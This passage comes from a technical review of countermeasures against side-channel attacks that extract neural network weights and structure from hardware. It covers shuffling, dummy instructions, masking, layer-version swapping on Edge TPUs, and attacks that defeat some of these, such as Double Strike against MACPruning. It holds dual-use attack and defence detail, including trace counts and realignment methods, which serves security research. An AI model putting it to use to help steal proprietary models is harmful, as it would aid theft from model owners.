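Correlation analysis compares many traces at the moment when the chip handles a particular weight. Shuffling the order of the multiplications changes that moment from trace to trace. If a multiplication can happen at any of 100 positions, only one trace in 100 has it at the position the attacker examines, and the correlation falls to a hundredth of its original value. The attacker then needs 10,000 times as many traces, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, a rule that *MACPruning* also uses. An attacker can reduce this factor to about 100 by adding up the signal over all 100 positions, because the sum always includes the right moment, although it also includes more noise.

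The random order must also stay secret, but the chip might leak it while generating it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* addresses this by modifying Fisher–Yates, a standard algorithm for shuffling a list, to resist side-channel attacks.

Random delays have a similar effect. Ibex, a popular open-source processor core, has a built-in option that inserts dummy instructions at random intervals. In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) tested how well this protects weights from an electromagnetic probe. They built the processor on an FPGA and had it multiply five inputs by five secret weights.

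One of the four types of dummy instruction, a division, takes 37 clock cycles, while the others take one or two, so the recordings fell into groups of distinct lengths. The researchers kept only recordings of similar length, which were mostly aligned, and still recovered all five weights from these.

The ShuffleV design holds several upcoming instructions in a small buffer and randomly picks one that is ready to run. It can also insert dummy instructions without using slow division. The software needs no changes.

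| Processor | Slowdown | Traces needed to recover the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ibex without a defence | None | 150 to 670 |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | 37.5% | 10,000 to 37,000 |
| ShuffleV, shuffling four instructions | 13.7% | 45,000 to 130,000 to narrow each of the first four to five candidates; fifth not found |
| ShuffleV with shuffling and dummy instructions | 41.8% | None found with 1 million |

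Shuffling alone made inference 9% to 13% slower on complete image classifiers, from MobileNetV2 to ResNet50. In a separate test on a small network, shuffling increased energy use by 14%, while Ibex's dummy instructions increased it by 44%.

These are good results for the overhead, and the test favoured the attacker because the software marked the start of each computation. But the researchers stopped at 1 million traces, and other groups have recorded up to 20 million from a single device. They also attacked only five weights, so it is reasonable to expect that later weights are protected, but they did not measure this.

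Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* that shuffling the multiplications within a neuron doesn't stop an attacker from identifying the activation function by its running time. Their own defence desynchronises the traces.

### A cheap defence that failed

*MACPruning* goes further and skips some multiplications. In the first layer, the chip always processes the pixels that matter most for accuracy and randomly skips some of the others. Suppose it skips each of the first five pixels half the time. The fifth multiplication happens at its usual moment only if the chip performs it and all four before it, which has a 1 in 32 chance. By the rule above, the attacker needs 32², or 1,024, times as many traces. Each further weight multiplies this number by four.

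On a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running MobileNetV2, the defence increased inference time by 0.61% and reduced accuracy on small colour photos from 93.15% to about 91.5%. The leakage measured from 100,000 electromagnetic traces matched the formula well.

Within a year, *Double Strike* showed how to get around this defence. The program has to check whether each pixel is important and, if not, whether to skip it. These checks produce three different instruction sequences, each with its own length and shape in the trace. An attacker can therefore tell which pixels the chip skipped, cut out the trace segments for important pixels, and realign them so that ordinary correlation analysis works.

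The researchers targeted the first eight weights of each neuron and recovered 96% of the important ones. Because the defence's original code was not public, they wrote their own version, so some of the leakage might be specific to their program. But they also outline an attack on a version without the branches that leak information. It exploits the distinction between important and unimportant pixels, which the defence needs in order to preserve the network's accuracy.

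The original formula was correct for an attacker who looks at fixed moments in the trace, but it didn't apply to one who first works out what the chip did. The dummy instructions in Ibex failed for the same reason.

### How masking works

Masking removes the link between the signal and any value the attacker can predict. The chip splits each value x into two shares, a random number r and the difference x − r, and processes them separately.

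If the input is 7, the secret weight is 3, and the chip draws the random number 12, the shares are 12 and −5. Multiplying each by the weight gives 36 and −15, which add up to 21, the same as 3 × 7. In the next inference the chip might draw 40, so the shares would be 40 and −33 and the products 120 and −99. The attacker knows the input is 7 but can't predict either product. Practical designs use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does, so that each share on its own is equally likely to take any value.

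Splitting x into two shares, r and x − r, works for every linear step, because w · r + w · (x − r) = w · x. A convolution or a fully connected layer consists of such steps, so the chip can run it once for each share and keep the results separate, which roughly doubles the arithmetic.

Activation functions are harder to compute on shares. ReLU should leave 7 unchanged, but applied separately to the shares 12 and −5, it gives 12 and 0, which add up to 12. The chip must determine whether the sum of the shares is positive without ever calculating that sum directly. Designers build special circuits for this that work on the individual bits of the shares and use fresh random numbers. Max pooling has the same problem because it compares values.

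Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu built the first neural network hardware with masking in *MaskedNet* (2019). They protected a binarised network on an FPGA, but to limit overhead they did not mask the sign bit produced when the chip splits values into shares. They acknowledge that a sophisticated electromagnetic attack might still exploit this bit. In *BoMaNet* (2020), they masked the entire network, using special circuits for both the sums and the nonlinear steps.

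| Design | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| *MaskedNet*, partly masked | 2.7 times the logic blocks, 1.7 times the registers and 1.3 times the memory blocks |
| Fully masked successors | 3.5% slower, 5.9 times the area |
| A separate design, known as a threshold implementation | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy |

The first row comes from *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey by Méndez Real and Salvador, and the other two from Breier and colleagues. The slowdown is small because extra circuits can process both shares at once. A processor that runs masking in software has no such circuits, so it takes longer. *MACPruning* cites a 127% overhead for masking a network, compared with 18% for shuffling.

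*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) tested the fully masked design with up to 2 million traces and found it secure. Masking with two shares protects against attackers who examine one moment at a time, but an attacker who combines the signals of both shares can still learn about the hidden value. *Kraken* similarly combined several moments to extract weights faster. The researchers therefore added light shuffling, which makes it harder to find the two moments to combine.

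A correct masking scheme can still fail in hardware because neighbouring circuits influence each other. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a 2024 study by Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues that described heat-induced power leakage from masked neural networks.

### Swapping the weights on an Edge TPU

All the defences so far that change the computation need control over the hardware or individual instructions, which the buyer of a finished accelerator doesn't have. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) moves the defence into training instead. It comes from the North Carolina group that had already extracted network structures from Google's Edge TPU.

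One defence is to train several versions of each layer, with different weights but the same function. Any version of one layer works with any version of the next, and training penalises versions that are too similar. For each inference, the device picks a random version of every layer. The Edge TPU can't execute "if" statements, so it combines all the versions, multiplying the chosen one by 1 and the others by 0.

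Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with a standard statistical test that compares traces for one repeated input with traces for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a leak. In a digit recogniser with two versions per layer, the defence reduced the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so an observer would need about ten times as many traces to reach the original score.

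In the first layer, the score hardly changed, falling from 155 to 152. The researchers attribute this to the input, which leaks regardless of the weights. That is plausible, but it means the test can't show how well the defence protects the first layer's weights, which an attacker usually needs before moving on to the second layer.

The digit recogniser took 3.4 times as long per inference. For a variant of EfficientNet, the researchers protected only the first two layers, with three versions of each. The peak scores fell by 71% and 49%, but inference still slowed from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

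A stronger setting, with eight very different versions, lowered the score below 4.5 for most of the digit recogniser's second layer and reduced the first layer's peak to 42. But this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, which alone would reduce a score by a factor of 2.2. At 100,000 traces, the peak would be about 94, so the improvement is smaller than it seems.

The study doesn't report an attempt to extract weights from the protected networks, so the number of traces a thief would need is unknown. The defence also has a weakness in principle, because the versions are interchangeable and a thief needs only one working version of each layer. For convolutions, the Edge TPU calculates every version in each inference, in random order, and then discards all but one result, so the weights of every version still pass through the chip.

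### Hiding the structure

These defences are designed to protect the weights, not to hide the structure. Masking changes the numbers a chip handles but not how many multiplications a layer needs. It may slow every layer, but a layer with twice as much work will still take about twice as long. *No TPU Left Behind* and *Double Strike* both assume the attacker already knows the structure.

Shuffling instructions does little to hide layer timing either. ShuffleV moves a multiplication by at most about 19 clock cycles, whereas one inference of a small MobileNetV2 takes 726 million cycles. The total running time also barely varies between runs, which is useful for real-time systems but also helps an attacker who times the layers.

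To hide the network's structure, a designer has to make different layers look alike. For activation functions, lookup tables can do this with little overhead when the numbers have only 8 bits. Méndez Real and Salvador warn that the overhead can otherwise be high. On the 8-bit chip in *CSI NN*, a ReLU padded to match the slowest sigmoid would run 37 times slower.

A designer can pad whole layers with useless multiplications in the same way. In the small network from the first section, making the fully connected layer as long as the convolution would increase the total number of multiplications by an estimated 57%. Rounding both layers up to the next power of two would add an estimated 32%, but the attacker could still narrow each layer's size to a range. The extra multiplications would have to look like real ones in the trace. The attacker could still count the layers unless the designer also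 added fake ones.

Fusing neighbouring layers saves time but offers little protection, because an attacker can train a program like ModelSpy to recognise fused layers.

For accelerators on FPGAs, Narkthong and colleagues describe two defences meant to hide the network's structure. One shuffles the order in which the chip reads weights from memory and adds dummy reads. The other, *NNReArch*, changes how the accelerator schedules its work. Both conceal the pattern of activity that an attacker uses to identify layers in a trace, but not the values.

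### GPUs and the chip makers

Researchers disagree about whether shuffling would work on a GPU. Kurian and colleagues argue that it is unsuitable for GPUs and TPUs because it assumes a processor that does one operation at a time. Horvath and colleagues, who have extracted weights from GPUs, expect shuffling or masking to hinder such attacks significantly. Both points have some merit, because a GPU does thousands of multiplications at once but still adds up the products for each output in a sequence of steps, which software could vary. GPU libraries order operations for performance, so varying the order could slow the computation, but it is unclear by how much.

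Masking is harder on GPUs because they often use floating-point numbers, and the two shares add up to the original value only if the chip doesn't round them. Suppose a chip with 16-bit floating-point numbers splits 0.3 using the random number 1,000. The other share should be −999.7, but the nearest available number is −999.5, so the shares add up to 0.5. Masked designs therefore use integers or fixed-point numbers.

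Starting each running total in a convolution at the kernel's bias instead of at zero adds much less overhead. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker then has to guess the bias and first weight together, from about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 65,536. This only slows the attacker down at the start of each kernel, since the later weights can again be tested one at a time. It also doesn't suit 8-bit networks that store biases as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

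Future tests of defences on GPUs will need more than the million traces common in studies of microcontrollers. In simulations with realistic noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than 10 million traces to extract even the first layer of an undefended network, so withstanding 1 million traces under those conditions would not show that a defence works.

Chip makers have offered few defences designed for neural networks. NVIDIA responded to *BarraCUDA* by advising users to prevent physical access, and no GPU maker appears to have announced masking or shuffling for neural networks. The clearest example of an available defence is the dummy-instruction option in Ibex, the processor core of the open-source security chip OpenTitan. Narkthong and colleagues designed ShuffleV as a direct replacement for Ibex, but a manufacturer would have to build it into new chips. A Google grant programme supported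 *No TPU Left Behind*, and several Google employees gave feedback. The paper's defence needs no new hardware, so developers could use it on Edge TPUs already in use if they can accept inference that takes about three times as long.
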